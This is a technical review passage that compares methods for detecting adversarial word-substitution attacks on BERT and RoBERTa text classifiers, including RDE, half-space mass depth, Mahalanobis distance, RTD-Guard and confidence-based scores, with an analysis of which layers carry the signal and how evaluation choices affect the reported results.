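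In *RTD-Guard*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) reran both methods on the benchmark's attacks against BERT, leaving out SST-2. The plain Gaussian failed similarly on Yelp, with AUCs of 65.1% to 66.3%. RDE's AUCs were all within about two points of the originals. Its detection rates hardly changed on IMDB, but on Yelp they fell from 92.7% to 83.8% for PWWS and from 99.8% to 92.1% for TF-adjusted. The rerun makes an error in the original tables less likely, but it provides little evidence about how RDE would do with other classifiers or datasets, because it used the same ones.

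It also shows that RDE is no longer the strongest detector on this benchmark. RTD-Guard uses a separate language model, trained to spot replaced words, to find the five most suspicious pieces of text. It then masks them and measures how much the classifier's confidence changes. RTD-Guard had the best results in 11 of the 12 combinations and flagged at least 96.3% of the adversarial texts in each. RDE was ahead only for TF-adjusted on IMDB, with 98.7% against 96.3%.

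Gao, Dou and colleagues (2023) also used BERT but reported less favourable results in *On the Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Efficient Data-free Adversarial Detection*. On AG-News, RDE clearly beat their Mahalanobis detector, with an F1 of 86.7% to 79.6% against TextFooler. On IMDB, the Mahalanobis detector had the higher F1 against all three attacks they tried, for example 81.8% to 75.6% against TextFooler. Yoo and colleagues had found RDE ahead there, with 93.5% to 87.9% for the plain Gaussian.

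Gao and colleagues altered texts from the classifier's training set, whereas Yoo and colleagues altered test texts, and this difference could matter. In Gao and colleagues' IMDB results, the two detectors were also within half a point of each other in overall accuracy, so the difference in F1 may come from where each detector's threshold was set. Even so, these IMDB results don't support the large advantage that RDE has in the original benchmark.

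### Nine attacks and half-space mass depth

Colombo and colleagues extended the benchmark to nine attacks and named the result STAKEOUT. It covers IMDB, AG-News and SST-2, again with BERT and RoBERTa. Three of the five new attacks alter characters. One simulates typing errors, while TextBugger and DeepWordBug swap, delete or substitute letters. The other two new attacks replace words. Kuleshov and colleagues' attack chooses replacements with similar word vectors, and IGA searches for replacements with a genetic algorithm.

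Colombo and colleagues set each detector to flag 90% of the adversarial texts and measured how many clean texts it also flagged. With features from BERT's penultimate layer, the Mahalanobis distance flagged 49.7% of clean texts on average, and half-space mass depth, the score behind LAROUSSE, flagged 32.1%. With RoBERTa, the figures were 44.1% and 29.0%. Computing the Mahalanobis distance from BERT's logits instead lowered its figure to 32.3%. Even with the best possible threshold, half-space mass depth misclassified 17.9% of texts for RoBERTa and 19.5% for BERT.

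These averages hide large differences between collections:

| Collection | Clean texts flagged, Mahalanobis distance | Clean texts flagged, half-space mass depth |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 30.5% | 14.5% |
| AG-News | 37.2% | 39.8% |
| SST-2 | 71.3% | 42.8% |

Half-space mass depth has a clear advantage on both collections of film reviews, but not on AG-News. SST-2 is again the hardest dataset. The Mahalanobis distance flags almost three quarters of the clean sentences there when it is set to catch 90% of the attacks.

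Results also vary by attack. With BERT, half-space mass depth wrongly flagged 7.9% of clean texts when the attack was TF-adjusted, 18.3% for TextFooler, 60.9% for IGA and 68.9% for simulated typing errors. IGA failed on IMDB, where detection is easiest, which probably raises its average. The nine BERT averages have a mean of about 37%, compared with 32.1% in the overall results, so these averages are more reliable for ranking attacks than as exact rates.

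Colombo and colleagues conclude that attacks on words are harder to detect than attacks on characters, but their averages for BERT suggest the opposite. With half-space mass depth, the mean false positive rate is about 31% for the six attacks on words and 50% for the three on characters. With the Mahalanobis distance, the rates are about 48% and 59%.

A language model did better than either detector against some attacks. For DeepWordBug with BERT, perplexity wrongly flagged 38.8% of clean texts, compared with 48.8% for half-space mass depth and 60.0% for the Mahalanobis distance. A language model assigns low probability to misspelled words even if the classifier's features stay close to normal. Colombo and colleagues suggest combining different kinds of score.

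The choice of clean texts matters too. Across ten repeats of each test, each with a different sample, the false positive rate on IMDB varied by more than 30 percentage points for two of the attacks, the one that adds typing errors and the one by Kuleshov and colleagues. Part of this variation comes from the measure, which is the false positive rate when the threshold is set to catch 90% of attacks. If catching one more point of attacks means flagging another five points of clean texts, then a new sample that shifts detection by two points changes the false positive rate by ten.

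#### Which Mahalanobis detector did half-space mass depth beat?

Colombo and colleagues say that their Mahalanobis baseline follows Yoo and colleagues, but their formula uses only an ordinary mean and covariance for each class, without kernel PCA or MCD. The results also suggest that the baseline is the plain Gaussian. The table gives the average AUC with BERT over IMDB, AG-News and SST-2 for the three attacks that both benchmarks cover on all three datasets. The plain Gaussian and RDE columns average figures from Yoo and colleagues, and the other two columns are from STAKEOUT.

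| Attack | Plain Gaussian | Mahalanobis distance in STAKEOUT | Half-space mass depth | RDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 89.3% | 89.8% | 93.3% | 94.1% |
| PWWS | 87.6% | 88.0% | 91.3% | 92.4% |
| BAE | 87.8% | 87.5% | 91.3% | 91.6% |

STAKEOUT's Mahalanobis results are within half a point of the plain Gaussian's and about four points below RDE's. Colombo and colleagues therefore showed that half-space mass depth beats a plain Gaussian, but they did not show that it beats RDE. On these averages, RDE is level with half-space mass depth or slightly ahead, although the texts came from different samples and gaps of about one point could easily be due to chance. A fair test would run both detectors on the same texts, including texts from the five attacks on which neither benchmark tested RDE.

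### Why Raina and Gales found weaker detection

Raina and Gales tested the Mahalanobis distance on five tasks, and its F1 was only 0.75 to 0.78. If half of the texts are adversarial, a detector that flags everything has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67. Perplexity scored 0.67 to 0.69, hardly better than flagging everything.

Raina and Gales's best detector on most tasks was a linear classifier that uses the same kind of hidden features. It multiplies each of the 768 features by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total to a probability that the text is adversarial. They trained it on the victim model's training texts and an attacked version of each one. Its F1 was between 0.80 and 0.99.

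The tasks were to predict sentiment in IMDB reviews, emotion in Twitter messages, topics in AG-News, categories in DBpedia's encyclopedia data, and scores in Linguaskill, a spoken English test. For the first four, the attack was PWWS with a fixed number of word replacements. For the English test, the attacker added the same three words to every answer to raise its score.

| Collection | Share of attacks that fooled the model | Mahalanobis distance | FGWS | Trained linear detector |
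|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 70% | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Twitter | 77% | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| AG-News | 65% | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| DBpedia | 52% | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Linguaskill | does not apply | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

Much of the apparent conflict between these results and those of Yoo and colleagues comes from a difference between detectors. Yoo and colleagues report an F1 of 88.8% for RDE against PWWS on IMDB and 89.3% on AG-News, but Raina and Gales used ordinary class Gaussians without RDE's robust steps. For a plain Gaussian with BERT, Yoo and colleagues report 81.5% and 78.0%, close to the 0.77 and 0.78 in the table.

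The remaining comparison is rough because the two papers compute F1 at different thresholds. Raina and Gales report the best F1 that any threshold gives, which is at least 67% on a balanced set because flagging every text achieves that. Yoo and colleagues set the threshold to give a false positive rate of 10%. Their plain Gaussian has an F1 of 34.8% against PWWS on SST-2 with BERT, far below what flagging every text would achieve. A looser threshold would raise that F1 without making the detector better at distinguishing adversarial text from clean text.

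Raina and Gales also appear to have counted failed attacks as adversarial, since they added an attacked version of every test text. This can limit F1 severely. Suppose that a share s of attacks succeeds, and a detector flags every successful attack and nothing else. Precision is then 1 and recall is s, so

F1 = 2s / (1 + s).

This comes to 0.82 for IMDB, 0.79 for AG-News and 0.68 for DBpedia. If altered texts that failed to fool the classifier looked exactly like clean texts, no detector could score higher. The linear detector scored 0.95 on AG-News, so it also detected many of these failed attacks. Even the Mahalanobis distance scored above 0.68 on DBpedia, so it must have detected some too.

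The linear detector had a considerable advantage over the density detectors because it was trained on the same kind of attack it then had to detect, while they were trained only on clean text. Raina and Gales checked whether this mattered by testing a detector trained on word replacements in Twitter messages against an attack that appends three words. Its F1 was 0.81, only slightly below its 0.84 on word replacements. This is encouraging, but it covers only one dataset and one new attack.

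Making a fixed number of replacements may also make an attack harder for a density detector to catch. An attack that always makes 25 replacements, rather than stopping when the label flips, can push a text further into the wrong class, where clean texts are common. *ADDMU* (2022) describes earlier detectors as performing poorly on adversarial texts that the victim model misclassifies with high confidence.

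#### Changing words or changing numbers

Raina and Gales tested whether the Mahalanobis distance works better on images because their values are continuous. They attacked the Twitter classifier by altering the vectors that represent the words instead of the words themselves. An attacker who can only submit text could not do this, but it let the researchers compare the two kinds of change on the same model.

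The Mahalanobis distance had an F1 of 0.85 against continuous changes, at the larger of two limits on their size, and 0.77 against replacements of six words. Raina and Gales conclude that it is better suited to continuous changes, and the linear detector to word replacements. They found a similar pattern with images. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.87 against large continuous changes to pixels, but at most 0.72 when they restricted each pixel value to four levels and attacked by switching between them.

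The size of the change seems to matter as much as its kind. With the smaller limit, continuous changes to the word vectors fooled the classifier 73% of the time, about as often as replacing six words did (77%). The Mahalanobis distance scored only 0.70 against these continuous changes. It did better against the word replacements, which moved the word vectors much further, by an average distance of 50.2 compared with 5.35. So the experiment shows that the best detector depends on the kind of attack, but not that the Mahalanobis distance generally detects continuous changes better than word replacements.

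### Attacks that fail

Leaving out failed attacks makes sense if the attacker can query the victim model freely and submit only texts that work. Yoo and colleagues point out that a real attacker will probably have no access to the victim model, in which case some submitted texts will fail to fool it.

They therefore also tested the detectors with failed attempts counted as adversarial. RDE's results hardly changed for TextFooler and PWWS on IMDB, since nearly all of those attacks succeed. For BAE and TF-adjusted, AUC fell sharply, though RDE still did better than the plain Gaussian in most cases. Some failed attempts were nearly identical to the original text, so there is little reason to flag them.

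A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that failed attempts look exactly like clean texts to the detector. If a share s of attempts succeeds and the AUC for successful ones is A, the AUC for all attempts is

s · A + (1 − s) · 50%.

BAE succeeded in 64% of its attempts on IMDB with BERT, and RDE's AUC for the successful attempts was 96.9%. Including the failed attempts would reduce the AUC to about 80%. TF-adjusted succeeded in only 11% of its attempts, so including its failures would reduce the AUC from 98.7% to about 55%. The detector would still be just as good at catching the texts that fool the classifier, so a low AUC in a test that includes failed attempts does not necessarily mean that the attack escapes detection well.

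Gao and colleagues ran their comparison both with and without failed attacks. On AG-News, including failed attacks left RDE's accuracy at about 85% for TextFooler but lowered it from 85.8% to 77.0% for PWWS. In Yoo and colleagues' benchmark, TextFooler succeeds in 81% of attempts on AG-News with BERT and PWWS in only 57%, so including failed attacks should lower accuracy more for PWWS. On SST-2, RDE's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point for each attack. Gao and colleagues' RDE results for IMDB with failed attacks are almost identical to those for SST-2, probably because of a copying error, so they are best ignored.

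More recent work still often leaves out failed attacks. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, tested a detector that masks important words one at a time and measures how far the victim model's features move. They used balanced sets and excluded every attempt that did not change the label. This is reasonable for comparing detectors on successful attacks, but it does not measure how many attempted attacks a detector would catch in practice.

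### When attacks are rare

Yoo and colleagues found that F1 fell when the test set contained fewer adversarial texts, and that it fell more on AG-News than on IMDB. In these less balanced sets, the number of adversarial texts depended on how often the attack succeeded. On AG-News with BERT, the TF-adjusted attack succeeds in 5% of attempts. RDE flagged 96.6% of the successful texts, but its F1 was 47.4%, compared with 95.4% in the balanced test. For BAE, which succeeds in 14% of attempts, RDE's F1 fell from 93.7% to 69.9%.

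Suppose that 1% of the texts a company receives are adversarial, and that its detector has RDE's rates for TextFooler on IMDB: it flags 96.6% of adversarial texts and 10% of clean ones. For 10,000 texts, the expected numbers are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 97 | 3 | 100 |
| Clean | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |

Only 97 of the 1,087 flagged texts (about 9%) are adversarial. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the company does with the flagged texts. If it discards them, it loses 990 genuine texts to remove 97 adversarial ones. If people review them instead, the detector reduces their work by almost 90% and misses only three attacks. For half of the flagged texts to be adversarial at the same detection rate, the false positive rate would have to be just under 1%.

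A detector that does well at a false positive rate of 10% may not do well at 1%. Yoo and colleagues' figures for TF-adjusted with BERT can be used to check this in part, because AUC also reflects the stricter thresholds. On Yelp, RDE flagged 99.8% of adversarial texts at a false positive rate of 10%, and its AUC was 96.4%. False positive rates above 10% must contribute at least 0.9 × 0.998 = 0.898 to the AUC, which leaves at most 0.066 for rates below 10%, where a perfect detector would score 0.1. RDE's average detection rate on Yelp for false positive rates from 0 to 10% was therefore at most about 66%.

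On IMDB, RDE's detection rate at 10% was slightly lower, at 98.8%, but its AUC was 98.7%. The part of the curve beyond 10% can contribute at most 0.9 to the AUC, so the part below 10% must contribute at least 0.087, which means that average detection in that range was at least 87%. RDE therefore looks better on Yelp if only the 10% threshold is considered, but at stricter thresholds it misses far more attacks on average there than on IMDB.

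## Which layer, and which directions within it, carry the signal?

Most of the detectors described so far use features from the penultimate layer, which is close to the best choice for attacks that replace words. The altered texts look like clean ones through most of a BERT-style classifier and stand out only in its last few layers. Out-of-distribution texts stand out from the first layer, so a layer that works well for one kind of input can be almost useless for the other.

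### Twelve layers compared

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification*, fitted a separate detector to each of the 12 layers of BERT and RoBERTa classifiers for IMDB, SST-2 and AG-News. They took adversarial texts from Yoo and colleagues' benchmark of four word-replacement attacks. For each classifier, they took out-of-distribution texts from the other two datasets and from Yelp.

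At each layer, Chiang and Lee estimated a separate mean for each class and one covariance shared by all classes, using 4,000 training texts per class. They scored each new text by its log-density under the class that fitted it best. For each layer, they measured how well this score separated 500 clean texts from 500 adversarial texts, and from 500 out-of-distribution texts. None of the clean texts was the original of an adversarial text in the same test. The TF-adjusted attack produced fewer than 500 adversarial texts, and only 40 for BERT on SST-2.

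In the first layer, adversarial texts had almost the same scores as clean ones, and detection stayed poor through layer 9. It improved abruptly at layer 10 and was usually best in the last layer, where the AUC was at least 80% for TextFooler and PWWS and at least 70% for BAE. For out-of-distribution texts, layer 2 was best in every combination, with an AUC of about 85% or more.

Chiang and Lee also used layer 2 to distinguish out-of-distribution texts from a pool of clean and adversarial texts. With BERT, the AUC was between 86% and 100%, which means the adversarial texts looked less unusual at that layer than the out-of-distribution ones.

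Chiang and Lee tried two ways to get one vector per text. They used the vector of the CLS token, a marker at the start of the text, and the average of all the token vectors. Both showed the same pattern, but it was more pronounced with the CLS token. One likely reason is that the classifier bases its decision on the CLS token's vector, so the effects of an attack must reach that vector.

Their score uses the best-fitting class instead of the predicted one, so it may understate the signal in the last layers from attacks that only just change the label.

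Colombo and colleagues found a similar trend in their STAKEOUT benchmark, using a measure that doesn't assume the features are Gaussian. At each layer, they computed the Wasserstein distance between the clean and adversarial features, which is the smallest average distance the points in one set must move to match the other. The last layers separated the two sets better than the first, most clearly on IMDB, and the best layer depended on the dataset. The Wasserstein distance depends on the scale of the features, so a layer with longer vectors can have a larger distance even if its two sets overlap just as much. Computing it also requires adversarial examples, and a density detector fitted only to clean text may not be able to use all of the difference between the two sets.

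### Unusual wording and unusual decisions

A word-replacement attack substitutes ordinary words into an ordinary text. In Chiang and Lee's data, the attacks changed fewer than a quarter of the words, and the altered texts matched the average vocabulary of the training set about as closely as clean texts did. Nothing in the attacker's search makes the features improbable in the early layers. But the search continues until the label changes, so the features must differ from those of the original text by the time the model computes its answer.

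An out-of-distribution text can differ from the training texts in topic, length and style at once. SST-2 and IMDB are both collections of film reviews with the same two labels, yet layer 2 of the IMDB classifier separated them with an AUC of 100%. Length probably explains this rather than topic, since SST-2's single sentences are far shorter than IMDB's reviews.

In the deeper layers of the same classifier, SST-2 and Yelp texts looked more like clean IMDB reviews, while AG-News items remained easy to distinguish. This makes sense because a model that learns to tell praise from complaint can treat a restaurant review much like a film review, but a news item often contains neither.

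For a company that classifies long film reviews, a detector at layer 2 would thus flag many genuine one-sentence reviews and miss most of TextFooler's altered reviews. A detector at the last layer would catch more of them but might accept restaurant reviews, which do not belong in the collection.

The two kinds of input also need different responses. Chiang and Lee argue that a classifier should decline to label out-of-distribution text, because its answer may be meaningless. For adversarial text, the system could try to restore the original wording, and its operator would want to know that someone is attacking it. They therefore propose first running a detector at layer 2 for out-of-distribution text, then one based on output probabilities for adversarial text.

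They define out-of-distribution text broadly, as any text from another dataset. A film-review classifier may well label a restaurant review correctly, whereas an adversarial text is misclassified by definition. So a detector that finds out-of-distribution text well doesn't necessarily find the model's errors.

Lee and colleagues found that features from a network's early layers often detected adversarial images better than features from its final layers, even against an attack called DeepFool. An attack on an image can change many pixels slightly, which may leave a texture that natural images lack. Replacing one common word with another leaves no such texture, which may be why the best layer for detecting adversarial images is not the best one for text.

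### The penultimate layer or the logits

The choice of layer matters even at the end of the model. In Colombo and colleagues' tests with BERT, computing the Mahalanobis distance on the logits instead of the penultimate-layer features cut the false positive rate from 49.7% to 32.3% at a detection rate of 90%, but raised the AUC only from 88.8% to 90.1%. With RoBERTa, the false positive rate fell by 12 points and the AUC hardly changed.

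For half-space mass depth, the penultimate layer was better. Switching to the logits raised its false positive rate by 3.7 points with BERT and 3.1 points with RoBERTa. The results by collection, again with 90% of attacks caught, show that this preference comes from AG-News:

| Collection | Mahalanobis, penultimate | Mahalanobis, logits | Half-space mass, penultimate | Half-space mass, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
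| IMDB | 30.5% | 18.6% | 14.5% | 12.8% |
| AG-News | 37.2% | 23.9% | 39.8% | 46.1% |
| SST-2 | 71.3% | 52.4% | 42.8% | 42.4% |

On SST-2, using the logits instead of the penultimate layer reduced the AUC of the Mahalanobis distance slightly, from 82.4% to 81.6%, but also lowered the false positive rate in the table by 19 points. The penultimate layer must therefore be better at some other thresholds. A user who needs a very low false positive rate cannot assume that the logits are the better choice.

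The model computes the logits from the penultimate features, so the logits contain no information that those features lack. The Mahalanobis distance probably benefits from using logits because a Gaussian is much easier to fit to them. A two-class classifier has two logits, so the covariance matrix is 2×2 instead of 768×768, and using logits avoids most of the directions with tiny variance that make the distance unreliable. Half-space mass depth uses no covariance matrix, so it has less to gain.

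If this explanation is right, RDE should gain less from the logits than a plain Gaussian does, because it already compresses the features. Colombo and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector did not compress them, so their results do not show whether this is true.

### Directions within a layer

An attack may affect some of a layer's 768 dimensions more than others. Principal components, ordered from most to least variation among training texts, are a convenient way to compare directions.

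Raina and Gales expected a well-trained classifier to concentrate the information it needs in the first few components. A successful attack must change these components to change the label. They predicted that it would also leave a trace, which they call residue, in the next components. The last components would be of little use for detection, because the model compresses almost everything out of them.

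They tested this on a classifier of emotions in Twitter messages. They removed all but a window of five neighbouring components, then used those five to measure the classifier's accuracy and to train a new linear detector on clean and adversarial examples. They then moved the window along and repeated the test. The classifier was most accurate with the leading components, but detection was best with components 5 to 10.

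The best window of components may depend on the number of classes. The means of six classes span at most five dimensions, so about five components could be enough to separate the six emotions, and the residue would appear just after them. With two classes, the residue might appear from the second component onward. This is only a guess, because the windowed test used a single dataset.

#### Why a trained detector finds the trace more easily

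Raina and Gales also measured how far an attack shifted the average size of each component, in standard deviations of the clean data. The shift averaged 1.20 standard deviations over all components on Twitter but only 0.20 on the spoken English test, where their linear detector nevertheless did much better. The attack on that test added the same words to every answer, and a trained detector seems to benefit most from a consistent shift, even a small one.

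A density detector has no examples to learn the direction of the shift from, so it has to add up deviations in every direction. Suppose that the features of clean texts are independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and that an attack always shifts the same five features by 1. The average squared Mahalanobis distance then rises by 5. With 768 features, the squared distance of clean texts has a standard deviation of √(2 × 768) ≈ 39, so an increase of 5 is hard to notice. With fewer irrelevant features, it becomes easier:

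| Detector | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, all 768 features | 54% |
| Mahalanobis distance, 100 features including the five | 60% |
| Mahalanobis distance, only the five | 80% |
| Ideal linear detector trained on these attacks | 94% |

Real attacks shift the features by different amounts in different texts. Some shifts must be much larger than this, since density detectors do far better in practice than the first row suggests. But the calculation shows why a linear detector can find a shift that a density detector using the same features can barely detect.

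#### What dimension reduction may discard

Reducing dimensions helps a density detector if the reduction keeps the directions that the attack affects. If the residue is usually around the fifth to tenth component, as on Twitter, ordinary PCA with 100 components would preserve it. Yoo and colleagues' results for TextFooler on IMDB with BERT are consistent with this. Ordinary PCA improved slightly on the plain Gaussian there, so the discarded directions apparently hurt detection more than they helped. RDE's kernel PCA components do not correspond exactly to those that Raina and Gales examined.

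Using only the logits reduces the features much more drastically, keeping only the directions that determine the class scores. The lost information may explain why half-space mass depth did worse with the logits on AG-News. For the Mahalanobis distance, the simpler fit seems to have helped more than the lost information hurt.

Discarding the later components looks riskier for out-of-distribution text. Podolskiy and colleagues used a RoBERTa classifier with 150 types of request and split each request's squared Mahalanobis distance into contributions from individual components. Unfamiliar requests stood out mainly in the components after about the 150th, all of which ordinary PCA with 100 components would have removed. They did not test adversarial text, but their result suggests that a compressed detector could work well against attacks and still miss unfamiliar topics.

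### Combining several layers

A detector can also use several layers at once. Lee and colleagues compute a score M(ℓ) from the Mahalanobis distance at each layer ℓ and take the weighted sum

Σ α(ℓ) · M(ℓ).

Lee and colleagues learn the weights α(ℓ) by logistic regression on validation examples, so a layer that doesn't help gets a weight near zero. In one test, the detector had to recognise pictures of house numbers as foreign to a classifier of everyday objects. Combining the layers raised the detection rate from 54.5% to 91.5% at a false positive rate of 5%. They also tested the method on adversarial images and found that a detector tuned on one simple attack could detect more complex ones.

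In *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022) average the features across layers before computing any score, which is possible because all layers of a BERT-style model have the same number of features. Their detector, TRUSTED, then measures how central the averaged vector is among those of training texts in the predicted class. For each of many random directions, it finds the share of these training texts on each side of the new text and takes the smaller share. It then averages the smaller shares over all the directions.

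They tested TRUSTED and several alternatives on out-of-distribution text with four training collections and three kinds of model. The table gives the average AUC over 1,440 configurations:

| Features used | Depth score of TRUSTED | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 82.4% | 71.7% |
| Last layer | 92.6% | 93.8% |
| All layers, joined end to end | 96.1% | 90.4% |
| All layers, averaged | 97.0% | 81.2% |

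Using all the layers improves detection with the depth score but worsens it with the Mahalanobis distance. Colombo, Gomes and colleagues suggest that the Mahalanobis distance does worse because the combined features do not fit a Gaussian well. The best choice of layers therefore depends on the score.

The Mahalanobis distance on the logits reached 71.7% here, compared with 90.1% for adversarial text on BERT in STAKEOUT. The datasets differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the gap fits Chiang and Lee's findings. A successful attack must change the logits, but much of what makes an unfamiliar text unusual may be lost by the time the model computes them.

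Averaging all layers could weaken the signal from an attack. Suppose that each of 12 layers varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, and that an attack shifts only the last three, each by 1. The average of all 12 shifts by 0.25 and has a standard deviation of 0.29, so the shift is 0.87 standard deviations. Averaging only the last three gives a shift of 1.73 standard deviations. Neighbouring layers are strongly correlated in practice, so the difference would not be the same, but including nine uninformative layers is unlikely to help.

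A third method keeps the scores of the layers separate. Darrin, Staerman and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection*, work in four steps:

1. Score the text at every layer against every class, for example with the Mahalanobis distance.
2. For each class, put the scores from all layers in a list and compare it with the lists of clean training texts, using a general method for finding outliers.
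3. Keep the result for the class where the text looks least unusual.
4. Flag the text if even that result is above a threshold.

The method learns from clean texts which combinations of layer scores are normal, so it needs no abnormal examples. Darrin and colleagues tested it on more than 186 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets in four languages. The last layer was rarely the best for finding out-of-distribution text. The combined layer scores did about as well as the best single layer, which a user could identify only with examples of the unfamiliar text.

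This method might suit adversarial text better than averaging the features would, because a text that looks ordinary for nine layers and then suddenly unusual could have an abnormal list of scores even if no single score is extreme. But step 3, like Chiang and Lee's score, uses the best-fitting class, so it could miss an attack that has only just changed the label. Using the predicted class instead would avoid this.

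The experiments by Darrin and colleagues and those with TRUSTED cover only out-of-distribution text. Lee and colleagues included adversarial inputs, but only images. Colombo and colleagues call multi-layer detection of textual attacks a promising direction, but their own detector, LAROUSSE, uses only the last layer.

### Choosing a layer without attack examples

Clean text is enough to set a threshold. Chiang and Lee, for example, set theirs so that each step of their method flagged 5% of clean development texts. But this works equally well at good and bad layers, so it does not help a user choose a layer.

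Out-of-distribution text is easy to collect, but it would be a misleading substitute for attack examples when choosing a layer. In Chiang and Lee's experiments, layer 2 was always the best at detecting other datasets, but adversarial texts look like clean texts at that layer.

A user who runs the victim model can usually generate attack examples, since the common attack programs are public. It is harder to know whether the layer that works best for known attacks also works for new ones. Chiang and Lee's results suggest that it may, because the same pattern held for four attacks, three collections and two kinds of model. The results support using the last layers by default in 12-layer classifiers, even without attack examples, but not necessarily in language models with many more layers.

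However, all four of those attacks replace words. A misspelling can split a familiar word into an unusual sequence of tokens, which might already be visible in the early layers. A detector that also uses early layers could have an advantage against misspelling attacks.

Clean text may still help a user choose a layer. At each layer, the user could assign each clean text to the class whose Gaussian fits it best and check how often that class matches the model's final label. If attacks become detectable where the model forms its decision, matches should become more frequent at about the layer where detection improves. Testing this would require attacks, but if it held across many models, later users could choose a layer from clean text alone.

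## What access does a detector need, and can output probabilities replace hidden features?

A density detector such as RDE needs the victim model's hidden features and labelled text similar to the model's training data. Usually only the model's owner has both. A customer who sees only the output probabilities can still detect most word-replacement attacks. The model's confidence alone works about as well as RDE against TextFooler and PWWS, though worse against more careful attacks. A detector that masks suspicious words and queries the model again has outperformed RDE.

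### What a density detector requires

Anyone who runs the victim model on their own computers can read its hidden features. They usually do this with a hook, a short piece of code that copies a layer's output each time the model processes a text. A customer who uses the model over the internet normally receives only a label, with or without probabilities.

The detector also needs labelled clean text to fit each class separately. Yoo and colleagues used 8,000 training texts and assumed that the model's owner still has them. Unlabelled text of the same kind might be enough, because the model's own predictions could serve as labels. These predictions are right more than 90% of the time, and MCD tolerates some mislabelled texts. After fitting, the detector no longer needs the texts, but RDE keeps the features of all 8,000, about six million numbers, because kernel PCA compares every new text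 with them.

After each update of the victim model, the owner must run the clean texts through the new model, fit the Gaussians again and reset the threshold. Retraining changes what the 768 features represent, so the old Gaussians no longer describe clean text, even if the model's answers hardly change. The computation is quick, but the owner has to keep suitable text for as long as the model is in use. Detectors that use only probabilities need less work, but the owner must still check their thresholds, since a new model may be more or less confident on clean text.

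Some users have the model's weights but not its training text. Gao and colleagues note that, for privacy and security reasons, some companies supply a trained model without the customer data used to train it. These users can read the hidden features but need other clean text to fit the detector.

### Eight detectors compared

The last column shows how many passes through the victim model each score needs, including the one that produces the model's ordinary answer. Every detector in the table except UAPAD also needs some clean text to set its threshold.

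| Detector | Hidden features | Output probabilities | Clean data | Attack examples | Extra model | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDE | yes | label only | labelled training text | no | no | 1 |
| LAROUSSE | yes | label only | labelled training text | no | no | 1 |
| Maximum softmax probability | no | yes | threshold only | no | no | 1 |
| Perplexity | no | no | threshold only | no | GPT-2 | 0 |
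| FGWS | no | yes | word counts from training text | yes, to define rare words | no, but a synonym dictionary and word vectors | 2 |
| MLMD | no | label only | threshold only | yes, for the threshold | RoBERTa | about 3 per word |
| UAPAD | no, but gradients and input vectors | label only | unrelated text | no | no | 2 |
| RTD-Guard | no | yes | threshold only | no | ELECTRA | 2 |

Published comparisons disagree about whether FGWS needs attack examples. Zhu and colleagues group it with the methods that don't, while Gao and colleagues list it as needing them. The original paper, *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, supports Gao and colleagues. In it, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) used attacked texts to choose the frequency below which a word counts as rare. But they generated these texts with one simple attack and also tested FGWS on other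 attacks, so a defender who can query the victim model could make the examples.

Reported running times can make density detectors look slower than they are in use. Zhu and colleagues measured 63.9 seconds for RDE on 2,444 news items, compared with 8.9 seconds for the victim model alone. Most of the difference is probably the time taken to fit RDE, which only happens once. At the victim model's speed, processing 8,000 training texts takes 29 seconds, and Yoo and colleagues report about 25 seconds for estimating the parameters. Adding the 8.9 seconds for the test items gives 63 seconds. After fitting, scoring a text should add little to the time needed to classify it.

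### Confidence as a detector

Because attacks normally stop once the label flips, the victim model often has low confidence in its wrong answer. Chiang and Lee found that the maximum softmax probability was close to 100% for most clean texts, but ranged from near its minimum (50% with two classes) to 100% for adversarial ones. They therefore flagged texts with a low maximum probability as adversarial.

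The table gives their AUCs with BERT as the victim model. The figures in brackets are those that Yoo and colleagues report for RDE.

| Attack | IMDB | SST-2 | AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 98% (97.7%) | 90% (87.7%) | 97% (96.9%) |
| PWWS | 98% (95.2%) | 88% (86.6%) | 94% (95.4%) |
| BAE | 97% (96.9%) | 75% (81.0%) | 89% (96.9%) |
| TF-adjusted | 82% (98.7%) | 85% (not tested) | 88% (97.5%) |

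Against TextFooler and PWWS, the two detectors are within three points of each other on every dataset. RDE is clearly better against BAE on SST-2 and AG-News, and much better against TF-adjusted. The pattern is similar with RoBERTa, where RDE leads by 12 points against TF-adjusted on both IMDB and AG-News.

These comparisons are rough because the two papers chose their clean texts differently. Yoo and colleagues used a random sample that included misclassified texts. Chiang and Lee split the successful attacks into two halves, kept the altered texts from one half, and took most of their clean texts from the originals in the other. Most of their clean texts were therefore ones that the model labelled correctly but mislabelled once the attack in question had altered them.

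TextFooler flips 99% of IMDB reviews, so for that attack this choice does little more than remove the misclassified reviews. The model is probably less confident about those, and removing them should make the maximum softmax probability look slightly better as a detector. TF-adjusted flips only 11%, and the reviews it can flip within its strict limits are probably ones the model was already less sure of. Using these as clean texts makes low confidence a less reliable sign of an attack, so the 82% for TF-adjusted on IMDB may understate how well the maximum softmax probability would do on ordinary clean reviews. This test included 500 adversarial texts, so a small sample does not explain the result.

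Chiang and Lee also found that the maximum softmax probability generally did better than a density detector on the same texts. Their detector fitted a Gaussian to BERT's last layer, but unlike RDE, it did not use kernel PCA or MCD, and it used the best-fitting class instead of the predicted one. The result therefore does not show that the maximum softmax probability does better than RDE.

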